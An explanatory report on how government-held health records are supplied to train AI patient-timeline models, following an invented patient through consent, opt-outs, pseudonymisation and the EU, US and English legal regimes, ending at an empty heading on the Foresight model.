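# Provenance and consent when governments supply health data to train AI models

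## How health records held by governments reach a model

Governments and public health services keep medical records on entire populations, and some now let researchers and companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models on those records, usually to predict patients' future illnesses. Training is a *secondary use* of a health record, meaning any use other than caring for the patient it describes. Research and planning are older examples. Patients gave the information to get treated, statutes and contracts permit some further uses and forbid others, and the people who typed the entries had their own habits and reasons for recording things as they did. It isn't obvious how much of this context is preserved in a model trained on the records.

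### What states hold

The health data a government holds depends a good deal on how the country pays for care. England's National Health Service (NHS) has family-doctor records, which contain most everyday diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, and national datasets on hospital stays, emergency visits, maternity and mental health. Governments that run insurance schemes, as in France and South Korea, mainly hold claims, which are bills that name a diagnosis or a procedure. Most rich countries also keep registries of cancers and deaths. These files contain medical facts, demographic details (name, address, patient number) and administrative details such as appointments and waiting lists, the three categories in NHS Digital's *Patient data and confidential patient information*.

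Denmark is the usual example of complete health data. Its registers cover the whole population over many years, and a personal identification number links them, according to the Danish Health Data Authority's *Better health through the use of data and digital coherence*. But the registers so far hold no diagnoses from primary care, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) notes in its catalogue of data sources. A Dane whose family doctor diagnoses diabetes may show up only through a prescription or a later hospital visit.

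### From the consulting room to a national dataset

Mrs Hall, an invented patient, is 58 and lives in Leeds. She feels tired, so her family doctor (GP) orders a blood test and then enters a code for type 2 diabetes. In ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, the code for type 2 diabetes is E11.

The doctor decides what to enter, but the GP practice decides who else may have it. Under UK law each practice is the *data controller* for its patients' records, which means it decides why and how personal data are used and is legally responsible for that use. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that the suppliers who run the practice's software are only processors and must follow its instructions. At this stage, the common-law duty of medical confidentiality limits what may be shared. Mrs Hall's *consent* to sharing within her care team is implied because she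 would expect the diabetes nurse to see the result. In its *National data opt-out operational policy guidance document*, NHS Digital, then the national data body, described the test as "no surprises" for the patient. The record that should exist at this stage is the entry itself, with a date and an author.

Even this first entry is imprecise, because it gives the date of a test and Mrs Hall may have had diabetes for years before that. A practice that earns payments for recording diabetes also has reason to record it thoroughly. If recorded outcomes differ systematically from real ones, a model trained on the records learns that error, which is called *label bias*.

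Next the entry goes to a national collection. In England, section 259 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012 lets NHS England, which absorbed NHS Digital in 2023, require organisations to hand over data. The *legal basis*, the ground on which the law allows someone to use data, is therefore a statutory duty. Mrs Hall's agreement isn't needed, and any objection she has registered doesn't stop the transfer, because the policy in NHS Digital's *Understanding the national data opt-out* exempts it. There should be a written copy of the legal instruction and a list of the fields it covers.

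The Health Bill now before Parliament may soon change who decides at this step. According to PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026), the bill would create a single patient record for everyone in England. Collis (2026), a trade-union policy officer, reports in *Health Bill threatens to derail Burnham's drive for public control* that it would also abolish NHS England. Ali, a GP in training, objects that the single record would move control from clinicians to politicians.

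The diabetes entry becomes much more useful when it is linked to Mrs Hall's later hospital admissions, her prescriptions and eventually her death certificate. The national body matches the files on her patient number and then replaces the number with a code. According to the Danish Health Data Authority's *Data for Statistics Denmark*, the authority delivers the files, and Statistics Denmark encrypts the identification numbers and loads the data into the researcher's project. The body that links the files chooses which files to use and the rule for matching them, and it should record both, along with how many people it failed to match.

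People use three words loosely for the result, and the differences matter in law:

- *De-identified* data are records from which someone has removed names and similar identifiers. This is a description of what was done, and settles nothing about legal status.
- *Pseudonymised* data carry a code in place of the identity, so that one person's events stay linked together.
- *Anonymous* data cannot reasonably be tied to a person, and most data protection law leaves them alone.

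The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, sets a threshold for anonymisation, and its *Introduction to anonymisation* treats any data that falls short as personal data. Wiggin's *Anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, a law firm commentary, quotes the ICO's concern that organisations will mistake a pseudonymised database for an anonymous one. The mistake is easy to make because the file has no names in it. But there may be only one woman born in 1968 in one part of Leeds who was diagnosed with diabetes in March and broke a hip the following June. Anyone who knows those facts about her could *re-identify* her by finding her row, and then read the rest of it.

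### Permission, mostly without consent

A university team now wants to train a model on the linked data. In England it applies to NHS England, which takes advice from an independent-minded advisory group, limits the extract to the fields the project needs, signs a data sharing agreement and publishes the approval in a release register. NHS England's *Secure Data Environment* sets out this process. Such a contract is generally called a *data-use agreement*, and it fixes what a recipient may do with the data. It rests on *purpose limitation*, the rule that nobody may use data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. This agreement is the most important document in the chain because it shows whether model training was written in as a permitted use.

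Nobody asks Mrs Hall. To see why that is lawful, it helps to separate two bodies of law that apply at once.

In England, the use of health records must satisfy both the duty of confidentiality and data protection law. According to the NHS's *Common law duty of confidentiality*, a holder can meet or set aside the duty through implied or explicit consent, a legal obligation, an overwhelming public interest (which rarely justifies sharing large volumes of data), or a statutory gateway. The main gateway is section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, under which a Confidentiality Advisory Group considers requests to use identifiable information without consent. Data protection law requires a separate legal basis. Consent is one option, but public bodies seldom choose it. Under official advice that the University of Oxford reproduces for its researchers, universities and NHS organisations should rely on a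 "task in the public interest". Companies and charities generally rely on "legitimate interests", according to the Medical Research Council's guidance, *Using data about people in research*. So a volunteer in a drug trial signs a consent form for reasons of ethics and confidentiality, while the hospital processes the volunteer's data on a different legal basis, usually a task in the public interest.

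The practical case for doing without consent is strong. These files cover tens of millions of people, many of whom have died. Consent also skews the sample. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort whose members all gave written consent. Those members are whiter, richer and better educated than the country as a whole. Because they joined in middle age, the cohort also contains no deaths before recruitment, which distorts the mortality a model learns. The team tested Delphi-2M on registry data from 1.93 million Danes, relying on data protection law instead of consent forms. That data came much closer to covering a whole population.

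The main objection is that people could not have expected their records to be used this way. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about brain recordings. Developers take datasets that clinicians gathered decades ago for limited purposes and use them to build general systems with open-ended uses. The same concern applies to health records. A public-interest basis is easier to explain to a patient for a study of diabetic eye disease than for a model that predicts a thousand diseases and that somebody may later adapt to tasks nobody has thought of yet.

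England's compromise is the *opt-out*, a registered objection that removes a person's records from uses otherwise allowed without asking. The government introduced it on 25 May 2018, and according to *Approval standards and guidelines* it gives no absolute right to stop information flowing. It covers less than most people would guess:

- It bites when a project relies on section 251 approval, and even then the advisory group can waive it in exceptional cases.
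- It does not apply to legally required disclosures, to work on communicable disease, or to data that meet the regulator's anonymisation code.
- It does not reach back. If Mrs Hall opts out in June, an extract that left in May stays where it is.

The anonymisation exception is important because NHS Digital treated pseudonymised extracts as compliant with the regulator's code as long as the recipient had signed the standard contract and agreement. An extract could therefore be anonymous enough to bypass Mrs Hall's opt-out and still legally be personal data about her. Patients are unlikely to have understood the policy that way.

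Permission also determines where the team works. Data holders used to send out a copy, sometimes on a disc or a USB stick, and a contract required the recipient to destroy it at the end, as Understanding Patient Data's *What are Secure Data Environments?* describes. In a *secure data environment*, approved users instead analyse records on a controlled computer system, and only checked results may leave. Denholm (2025), presenting the English system to researchers, said that users work remotely and cannot copy or download data, that every export is independently checked, and that access is removed when the project ends. Denmark's version has no internet connection. Users may email results out but not data on individuals, according to the Danish Health Data Authority's *The Secure Research Platform*.

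### From events to weights

Inside the environment, the team converts each history into *tokens*, the units the model takes as input. One medical event typically becomes one to ten tokens, according to *Federated Timeline Synthesis* (2025). *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) applied a recipe called ETHOS to American hospital records. The software splits each diagnosis code into its meaningful parts, replaces each measurement with the tenth of the range it falls into, inserts a token for the time between events, and discards the original dates. Mrs Hall's blood test becomes something like "sugar test, top tenth, a few weeks later, diabetes, type 2". The recipe turned the records of 228,508 patients into about 290 million tokens, with a median of 337 per patient and a maximum of 221,352.

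The modelling team chooses how to convert health records into tokens, and it can't undo those choices later. *Representation Before Training* (2026) reports a test in which raw hospital events were first mapped onto a standard clinical schema. The sequences shrank to 28.6% of their former length, and predictions improved in four of eight groups of tasks and got worse in two. The data-sharing agreement still applies to the tokens, because they are the patients' records in another notation. A *provenance record*, which documents where data came from, under what permission, and what people did to them, ought to list the conversion rules next to the agreement. Otherwise a later user cannot tell what the model never had a chance to learn.

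The next step is to train a *patient-timeline model*, which learns from sequences of coded medical events to predict the next event. The procedure resembles chatbot training, with diagnoses in place of words. The software gives the model Mrs Hall's history up to some point, the model assigns a probability to each possible next event, and the software compares those probabilities with what happened to her. The software then adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers inside it, to make the real event slightly more probable. It repeats this many times across everyone's histories.

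Delphi-2M also predicts when events will occur. It produces a daily rate λ<sub>j</sub> for each possible event *j*. The chance that event *j* comes next is λ<sub>j</sub> divided by the sum of all the rates, and the chance that it happens within a year is 1 − exp(−λ<sub>j</sub> × 365.25). Suppose, with invented figures, that Mrs Hall's rate for high blood pressure is 0.0002 a day and her rates for all events add up to 0.001. High blood pressure then has a 20% chance of being her next diagnosis and about a 7% chance of occurring within a year.

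Other models answer such questions by simulation. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the Comet models, which were trained on 115 billion events from the records of 118 million patients, supplied by Epic, a private American records company. Comet generates many possible futures for a patient, one event at a time, and the estimated risk of stroke is the share of those futures that contain one.

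This procedure does not separate the effects of illness from the effects of record-keeping. Hospitals diagnose 93% of septicaemia cases, and the rate of septicaemia that Delphi-2M predicted was eight times as high for people with any other hospital data on file as for people with none. Some of that difference reflects real illness, but some participants had no linked hospital records for part of their lives, and Shmatko and colleagues conclude that the model had learned gaps in the collection as though they were patterns of disease.

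### When the weights travel

A trained model can be easy to transfer to a hospital elsewhere, as Delphi-2M shows. The developers moved its 2.2 million weights to Denmark and ran the model on Danish records without retraining it. The average score for ranking who would fall ill (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The British participants' records did not have to be moved.

Who should decide on such a transfer, and under which rule, is much less settled than at the earlier steps. NHS England's instructions on outputs require researchers to submit everything, including code, for checking before it leaves the environment. Checkers apply statistical disclosure controls, such as suppressing a table cell that describes only two or three people. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a file of 2.2 million decimals, and nobody can tell by looking at such a file whether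 it is "individual-level data" of the kind Danish researchers may not send. The team behind Foresight, a model trained on records from 57 million people in England, avoided the problem by keeping the model and its predictions inside the environment under the original agreement, according to Ellershaw (2025). *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, argues that, as a general rule, findings should leave but a large model that may contain patient data should not.

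A controller can delete a patient's row from a file, or recall the file and demand proof of its destruction, but a trained model has no row to delete. Each patient's records adjust many of the model's weights during training, starting from the values left by earlier records, so the final weights depend on everyone's data jointly. The sure way to remove one patient's influence is to retrain the model without her records, which costs money and requires that somebody still has the other data. *Machine unlearning* refers to methods that try to remove the influence of chosen records without full retraining.

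Mixing a patient's record with others doesn't guarantee that all trace of her is gone. *Memorisation* means that a model retains details of particular training records, beyond general patterns. *Membership inference* means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given person's record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on HIV patients, for example, this alone would reveal that the person has HIV. How often memorisation or membership inference happens with health records has to be measured by experiment.

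Any model that starts this way raises three questions. Did the permission to analyse Mrs Hall's record also cover training a model on it? What information about her, and about the institutions that recorded it, ended up in the model? Can a hospital or company that receives the weights still keep to the limits that came with the records, when it signed nothing with her GP and may not know which datasets were used?

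## What laws and court rulings require

Where Mrs Hall lives determines whether permission to analyse her record also covers training a model on it. The European Union (EU) explicitly addresses model training in a statute. American law mostly depends on whether the data still identify anyone, and English law on whether the use serves health or care. In all three jurisdictions, the state may supply records for training without asking each patient first, and the law rarely deals with the trained model itself.

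| Regime | May the state supply data for training? | Must it ask, or let people object? | What must the recipient do? | Do the limits follow the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Health Data Space (from March 2029) | Yes, for health research under a permit | People may object, with exceptions | Work inside a secure environment, never re-identify anyone, publish results | Only if the model counts as personal data |
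| US, health privacy rule (HIPAA) | Yes, after de-identification | Neither | Nothing, unless a contract adds duties | No |
| US, federal genomic data | Yes, for approved projects | Depends on the consent given at collection | Keep to the approved project | Yes, for generative models |
| England | Yes, for health and care purposes | People may object to some uses | Keep to the data sharing agreement | No statute covers it; contracts and output checks decide |

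### The European Health Data Space

Regulation 2025/327, in force since March 2025, established the European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for sharing health records both between the doctors who treat a patient and for secondary use. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* reproduces the articles. The official version on EUR-Lex also has the recitals, a numbered preamble that judges use to interpret EU laws.

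Data holders must make available the seventeen categories of data listed in Article 51, which include patient records, insurance claims, genomes, and registries of diseases and deaths. Holders include hospitals, public insurers, private clinics, and the makers of wellness apps. Article 50 exempts individual researchers and microenterprises, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover. Many family-doctor practices would fit that definition, so a country that wants primary care in its national data may have to extend the duty to them by its own law.

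Article 53 lists the permitted purposes for access. Only public bodies may use the data for public health surveillance, policymaking and official statistics. Companies and universities can apply under scientific research, which Article 53(1)(e)(ii) says expressly includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including AI systems. Recital 61 calls for a reading of "research" broad enough to include privately funded work. The research must relate to health or care and aim to benefit patients, professionals or administrators, so a company that wanted clinical records to improve a general chatbot would have trouble qualifying.

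Article 54 bans using the data to make decisions that harm a person or group, set insurance premiums or loan conditions, decide on job offers, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. It also bans any use that conflicts with ethical rules in national law, but recital 62 excludes national consent rules from that ban. A member state therefore can't use the ban to restore a consent requirement. Member states still have some room under Article 51(4) to add safeguards for genetic, molecular, wellness-app and biobank data.

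A developer then needs a permit. Each country designates a health data access body, a public authority that decides on applications, normally within three months. Under Article 67, the applicant must describe the project, the data, the people who will handle them, and the safeguards against re-identification. Article 66 makes anonymised data the default, and the applicant gets pseudonymised data only after showing that anonymised data isn't enough. A patient-timeline model needs each person's events linked in order, so its developers will usually have to show this. The access body, or a trusted third party, keeps the key that links the pseudonyms to people.

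The permit states the purpose in detail, names the authorised people and lasts up to ten years, with one possible extension of up to ten more. The access body must publish it within 30 working days. The data in the environment must be deleted within six months of the permit's expiry. Article 68 has no equivalent rule for a model trained on the data. It does let the access body include "any specific conditions" in a permit, which could cover what happens to the model's weights.

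Article 71 gives patients a right to object without giving a reason, and they can later change their minds. An objection applies only to permits issued after it. Suppose a Danish patient opts out in June 2030, a month after an access body issued a ten-year permit covering her records. The developer may keep using them until 2040, or until 2050 if an extension counts as the same permit. A data holder that no longer needs to identify the people in its records also has no duty to do so just to honour an opt-out.

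Governments may create a further exception by national law. It has to meet three conditions:

- The applicant is a public body with a public health task, or someone acting for one.
- The purpose is public health, policymaking, statistics, or research that serves important reasons of public interest.
- The applicant can't get the data by other means in a timely and effective way.

A health ministry that commissioned a company to train a national prediction model might meet all three conditions. How often people's objections are overridden will depend on how each parliament writes its exception.

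Finally, the developer can work only inside what the Regulation calls a secure processing environment. Article 73 limits entry to the people named on the permit and requires logs of what they do. The access body must review every download request so that users take out only non-personal data. Under Article 61, users must publish their results within 18 months, and the published results may contain only anonymous data.

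None of these articles mentions model weights, so whether a developer can take them out of the environment depends on how the law classifies them. If a model trained on pseudonymised records is still personal data, its developer could use it inside the environment while the permit lasts but can't lawfully take it out, so hospitals elsewhere could not run it. If the weights are anonymous, the developer can take them out, as with a table of averages.

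Few legal restrictions apply to a model once it has been exported. The bans in Article 54 apply to people who process data obtained under a permit. An insurer that buys an exported model and runs it on its own applicants processes different data, so the ban, as worded, seems not to cover it. The developer would be in breach if it had trained the model for insurers, but that would be hard to show for a model that predicts a thousand diseases. Article 88 lets the EU impose extra protection on non-personal data sent outside the EU when technical progress could make people identifiable again, and this might cover some exported models.

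The risk of misclassifying a model falls heavily on the developer. Under Recital 79, the user of the data, rather than the state, is the data controller for work done under a permit. Extracting personal data from the environment can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that exported weights in good faith and later learned that they disclosed patients' records could be accused of this, although Article 64 requires the access body to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent. The access body may also revoke the permit and exclude the company for up to five years, but its listed powers don't include recalling a model.

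Nobody can yet apply for any of this. The rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, and from March 2031 for genomic and molecular data, clinical trials and research cohorts. The deadline of 26 March 2027 may matter more for models, because by then the European Commission, the EU's executive, must set the technical requirements for secure environments, which could specify how access bodies should examine weights before release.

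The Regulation covers the provenance of datasets more fully than that of models. Article 78 requires a quality label on data collected with public money. The label covers the data's source, completeness, population coverage, links to other datasets and any checks for bias. A developer would learn from it, for instance, that a national file lacks primary-care diagnoses. Holders must supply even data with the worst label.

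### Health data under the GDPR

Until 2029, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, and each country's own statutes govern the supply of health data. The GDPR will still apply after that. Article 9 bans the processing of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies, including explicit consent, medical care, public health, and scientific research on the basis of a law with suitable safeguards. The controller also needs a legal basis under Article 6, and anyone who applies for pseudonymised data in the Health Data Space must show one. National law matters a great deal because Article 9(4) lets countries add their own conditions for health and genetic data.

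The GDPR's purpose limitation rule, in Article 5(1)(b), has a large exception for research. Later use for scientific research counts as compatible with the original purpose if the controller applies safeguards such as pseudonymisation. For other uses, Article 6(4) requires the controller to weigh the link between the old purpose and the new one, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people, and the safeguards. Mrs Hall's blood test was meant to explain why she was tired. Most of those factors would count against using it to train a commercial product, which gives developers a strong reason to describe training as research. For work under a Health Data Space permit, recital 61 largely supports that description, but outside the scheme a regulator can still dispute it.

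### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is made up of the national data protection regulators. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, it gave its view on whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators cannot assume that such a model is anonymous, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, in mathematical form, and someone may be able to extract it.

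Under the Board's test, the likelihood that someone could extract training subjects' personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. In both cases the regulator considers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else. The developer must show this with documents, such as evidence of how it limited identifiable data in training and how the model performed under attack. Membership inference also counts, so a model could fail the test without reproducing a full record.

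The Opinion also deals with developers who had no right to the data. The consequences depend on what stays in the model and who uses it:

- Personal data remain in the model and the same developer deploys it. The regulator decides case by case how far the original breach taints the deployment.
- Personal data remain and another organisation deploys the model. That organisation must itself have checked, in proportion to the risk, that the model did not come from unlawful processing. It should look at the source of the data and at any ruling by a court or regulator.
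- The developer trained unlawfully but the model is truly anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to running it, so the breach does not carry over.

A regulator can order a developer to erase the unlawful data, the whole dataset or the model itself, and it may consider retraining as a milder remedy. If the model is anonymous, however, these powers apply to the developer's conduct in training, and a later user who did nothing wrong can normally keep using the model. This is an uncomfortable result for a patient whose records a company used without permission, because the more thoroughly the company anonymises the model, the less the lack of permission matters to later users. The Board would answer that data protection law protects people from the use of information about them, and an anonymous model no longer holds any. That follows from the GDPR, but it means that purpose limitation no longer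 restricts how the model is used.

The Opinion offers limited help on health data. Regulators must take "utmost account" of it, but it doesn't bind courts. It also expressly leaves out two subjects that matter most here, the special rules for sensitive data and the compatibility of purposes. The Board does cite a strict ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban in Article 9.

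On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the status of pseudonymised data. The case began with the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, which the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, handled. The SRB invited comments from former shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the commenters that Deloitte would receive them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found a breach. A lower court annulled that finding, but the Court of Justice set the lower court's judgment aside, according to its *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025).

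Under *EDPS v SRB*, pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. According to the law firm commentary in Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. But Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the duty to tell people who will receive their data is judged from the controller's viewpoint at the time of collection. A health service that holds the key linking the data to patients must therefore name the companies it supplies, even if those companies could never identify the patients.

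Developers may take comfort from the first point, but it fits medical histories poorly. Deloitte had comments without names, whereas a developer with Mrs Hall's timeline has a sequence of illnesses that may identify her even without a key. The ruling also makes it harder to say whether model weights are personal data. The same weights might be personal data for an access body but not for a hospital abroad, because an access body that still holds the training records could test the model against them much more easily. The EDPB had taken a more protective approach, asking what the controller *or another person* could do. The approach access bodies take when reviewing download requests will in practice determine how many models they release.

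### The AI Act and the digital omnibus

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates the product more than the supply of data. Its strictest data duties fall on "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices, systems that set prices for health or life insurance, and systems for emergency triage. Article 10 requires the provider to consider where its training data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The provider must also examine the data for bias, and the data must be relevant, representative enough and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These duties come close to requiring a provenance record, but the Act does not restrict the model to the original purpose, and Article 2 exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

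Compliance with the AI Act doesn't prove that training was lawful. Providers of high-risk systems must sign a declaration that includes compliance with data protection law, and the EDPB treats this declaration as one piece of evidence that a regulator may weigh. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest, in a package that member states gave final approval in June 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

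In November 2025 the Commission proposed a second package, often called the digital omnibus, that would amend the GDPR itself. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that one amendment would have changed the definition of personal data, so that data could fall outside it even if somebody could identify the person. This might have had a large effect on health records, because a developer without the key could have argued that pseudonymised records, and any weights trained on them, were non-personal in its hands and free to leave a secure environment.

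The governments of the member states, who negotiate as the Council of the EU, rejected that change. Their position of 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition, adds wording on pseudonymisation, and allows the use of sensitive data in AI training, subject to new safeguards. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents this as simplification. The privacy group noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the training provisions "digital expropriation", and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) also warns that making data easier to use would often weaken data protection. None of these changes is law, and the European Parliament has yet to agree its own position. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that a split in the centre-right EPP, the largest party group, had halted Parliament's negotiations.

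### The United States

The main federal health privacy rule implements the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996. It binds hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors, and government programs such as Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65. The rule does not cover data that meet its de-identification standard, so a holder may give such data to a model developer for any purpose without getting patients' consent, letting patients object, or signing a contract.

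The standard, in section 164.514 of title 45 of the federal regulations, offers two methods:

- **Safe Harbor.** The holder removes eighteen kinds of identifier that relate to the patient or to relatives, employers and household members. Names, telephone numbers and record numbers go. So do all dates more precise than a year, and places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of the postcode where more than 20,000 people share them. Ages over 89 become a single group. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remainder could identify someone.
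- **Expert Determination.** A person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of identification is "very small", taking account of other information reasonably available to the anticipated recipient, and documents the analysis.

Safe Harbor is easy to audit because an auditor can check the data against its list of identifiers. But the list was designed for tables, and a long sequence of diagnoses can single out a patient even after every listed identifier has been removed. Expert Determination can take sequences into account, but its quality depends on the expert. The expert also considers the anticipated recipient, much as the Court of Justice did in *EDPS v SRB*. Neither method requires anyone to check again after the data have been passed on or after a developer has trained a model.

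A *limited data set* is an intermediate form between identifiable and de-identified data. It lacks names and other direct identifiers but keeps dates and towns, which makes it much more useful than de-identified data for modelling illness over time. A holder may supply it without patients' consent for research, public health or the running of health services. The recipient must sign a data-use agreement that limits how the data is used and forbids identifying or contacting patients. Researchers who need fully identifiable records can ask an ethics board to waive the consent requirement.

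Federal agencies must also obey the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or number. An agency needs the person's written consent to disclose such a record unless an exception applies. The broadest exception covers any "routine use" that the agency has announced in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and that is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record. This is a weak form of purpose limitation, because the agency itself describes the use and patients learn of it only if they read the notice. Another exception allows disclosure for statistical research if the records are transferred in a form that doesn't identify individuals. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

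In practice, many of the limits come from the agreement. Researchers who receive identifiable Medicare files promise to use them only for the approved study, to keep them from outsiders, and to publish no table cell that describes fewer than eleven people. When the project ends, they must return or destroy the files and any "derivative files", including those that could identify people in combination with other information. Whether a model's weights could disclose a patient therefore matters under the contract, as it will in the EU when weights leave the secure environment. Weights seem to count as a derivative file if they could disclose a patient, and probably don't otherwise. The standard agreement predates such models and gives no test for deciding.

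The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, keeps human genomic datasets under controlled access. Researchers must apply to use the data for a named project and respect the limits in the participants' consent. In notice NOT-OD-25-081 of 2025, the agency warned approved users that generative AI models may leak their training data. Users may train such models for their approved project, but they may not share the models or their weights with anyone except collaborators on the approved application, or keep them after the project closes.

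This is the clearest case of limits that apply to a model itself. NIH avoids the argument over anonymity by treating the weights as derived from the data and giving them the same restrictions. As a result, hospitals can't use models that researchers aren't allowed to share with them, and other scientists can't easily check a result when researchers have to delete the model behind it. The rule covers only generative models and only genomic data in NIH's controlled-access repositories, so it doesn't apply to a model trained on Medicare claims or one that just sorts patients into risk groups.

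### England

English law controls the use of health data to train models through a power to collect the data, a limit on the purposes for sharing it, and a contract. Under section 254 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, the health secretary can direct NHS England to set up a national data collection, and NHS England can then require practices and hospitals to contribute. Under a condition Parliament added to section 261 in 2014, NHS England can share the data only for purposes connected with health care, adult social care or the promotion of health. Training a model to predict diabetes complications clearly meets this condition, but training one to price life insurance does not.

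The Act's wording leaves many cases unclear. A company may promise better diagnosis and also hope to sell a general product, and the Act does not separate those aims. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also loosened UK data protection law by defining scientific research to include commercial and privately funded work, which makes it easier for a company to claim the research exception to purpose limitation.

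The National Data Opt-Out applies on top of this. Before disclosing confidential information, an organisation checks its list of patients against the national register of objections and removes the whole record of anyone who appears there. This happens mainly when a project relies on section 251 approval. The opt-out has exceptions for legal duties, communicable disease, anonymised data, an overriding public interest, and a patient's explicit consent to a particular study. The consent exception is sensible, since someone who objects to general sharing may still want to join a cancer trial.

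A patient can register a separate objection, called a *Type 1 opt-out*, with her GP practice. It is meant to stop her identifiable GP record from leaving the practice for anything beyond her care, and it does not affect hospital data. Mrs Hall would therefore have to register two objections in two places to cover most of her records, and even then her hospital history could enter a pseudonymised training set under the anonymisation exception.

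The data sharing agreement limits what the recipient may do with the data, and violating it is a breach of contract and possibly of data protection law. No English statute decides whether those limits cover a model's weights. If the agreement doesn't mention models, the parties may disagree about whether the weights are personal data, a permitted output, or neither.

### Two courts on national databases

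Iceland's Supreme Court and Taiwan's Constitutional Court have considered whether a state may build a national health database without consent. Both cases predate the wide use of patient-timeline models. Each court accepted more than the patients' lawyers wanted but still found its country's law defective.

Iceland's parliament passed an act in 1998 that allowed a private company to assemble the whole country's medical records in one database. deCODE genetics won the licence. Patients could opt out, but the act gave them no clear way to do so for dead relatives. Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir asked the authorities to keep her late father's records out, and they refused. In case 151/2003 the Supreme Court held that she could not opt out on her father's behalf, but that she had an interest of her own in keeping his records out because they could reveal hereditary traits she might share.

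The court then found that the act failed to protect the constitutional right to privacy. The law required one-way encryption of identity numbers, but it did not firmly limit the other details in the database, such as age, place of residence, marital status and education, which together could identify someone. Parliament had left the real safeguards to the licence and supervisory bodies, and the court held that Parliament had to set them in the statute. The court overturned the refusal but did not hold that a state must obtain consent.

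Taiwan's government had for years supplied researchers with claims data from its compulsory national health insurance. A group of citizens asked the insurance agency to stop passing on their data, and the agency refused. In Judgment 111-Hsien-Pan-13 of August 2022, the Constitutional Court upheld the provision that lets public bodies and academic institutions use health data without consent for research in the public interest, provided the data or the published results don't identify people. But the court found that Taiwan lacked an independent data protection authority and a statute setting out who could store, link and transmit the insurance data, for what purposes and under what supervision. It also found that people had no right to object to use of their data beyond the original purpose. The court gave the government three years to correct these deficiencies.

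On consent, both courts wanted a legislature to define the purposes, safeguards and supervision in advance. A ministry that relies on a broad statute about "research" and leaves what happens to the model's weights to a contract is open to the criticism that the Icelandic court made of its parliament. This is only an analogy, since neither court considered a trained model. But the Icelandic court's reasoning on hereditary traits applies fairly well, because a model that reveals something about a father's genes also reveals something about his daughter, whether or not her own record was in the training data.

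### Asking first or letting people object

The main argument for an opt-out system is completeness, because a model trained on a sample skewed by consent may work worse for the people left out. Another is fairness, because Mrs Hall's diabetes treatment came from studies of earlier patients, and under an opt-out system her data could help later patients in turn unless she refused.

Critics reply that silence shows little about consent, since people who have never heard of a database haven't agreed to be in it. The right to refuse is also limited, because in both England and the EU an objection has exceptions and doesn't affect permissions already granted. Opt-outs can also skew the data if distrust is concentrated in particular communities. Better publicity and fewer exceptions can address the first two problems. Skew is harder to fix, but few people opt out of most schemes, so it should usually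 be smaller than under opt-in.

The case for opt-in consent starts from confidentiality. Patients tell doctors things they tell nobody else, on the understanding that the information is for their care. A data controller can withdraw a file but may be unable to remove a patient's data from a trained model, and it seems reasonable to ask before doing something that can't be undone. A signed form also gives later users of the model a clear record of what people agreed to, which a general statutory power doesn't.

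The counterargument is that consent offers less protection than it appears to. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and freely given, but a developer who can't foresee what a general model will do can't describe it specifically, and patients may not feel free to refuse a request from their own clinic. One person's consent also doesn't protect their relatives' privacy. The records of Guðmundsdóttir's father would have revealed just as much about her if he had signed a consent form.

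For most national datasets, the argument from completeness seems stronger, but only if people can object before training, since a later objection may have no effect. The EDPB suggests that developers who rely on legitimate interests offer an unconditional right to object from the outset and leave a reasonable gap between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people have time to exercise their rights. Both measures would help here, but neither the Health Data Space nor the English opt-out requires such a gap before training.

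## Foresight: a model trained on England's records under a Covid-19 permission

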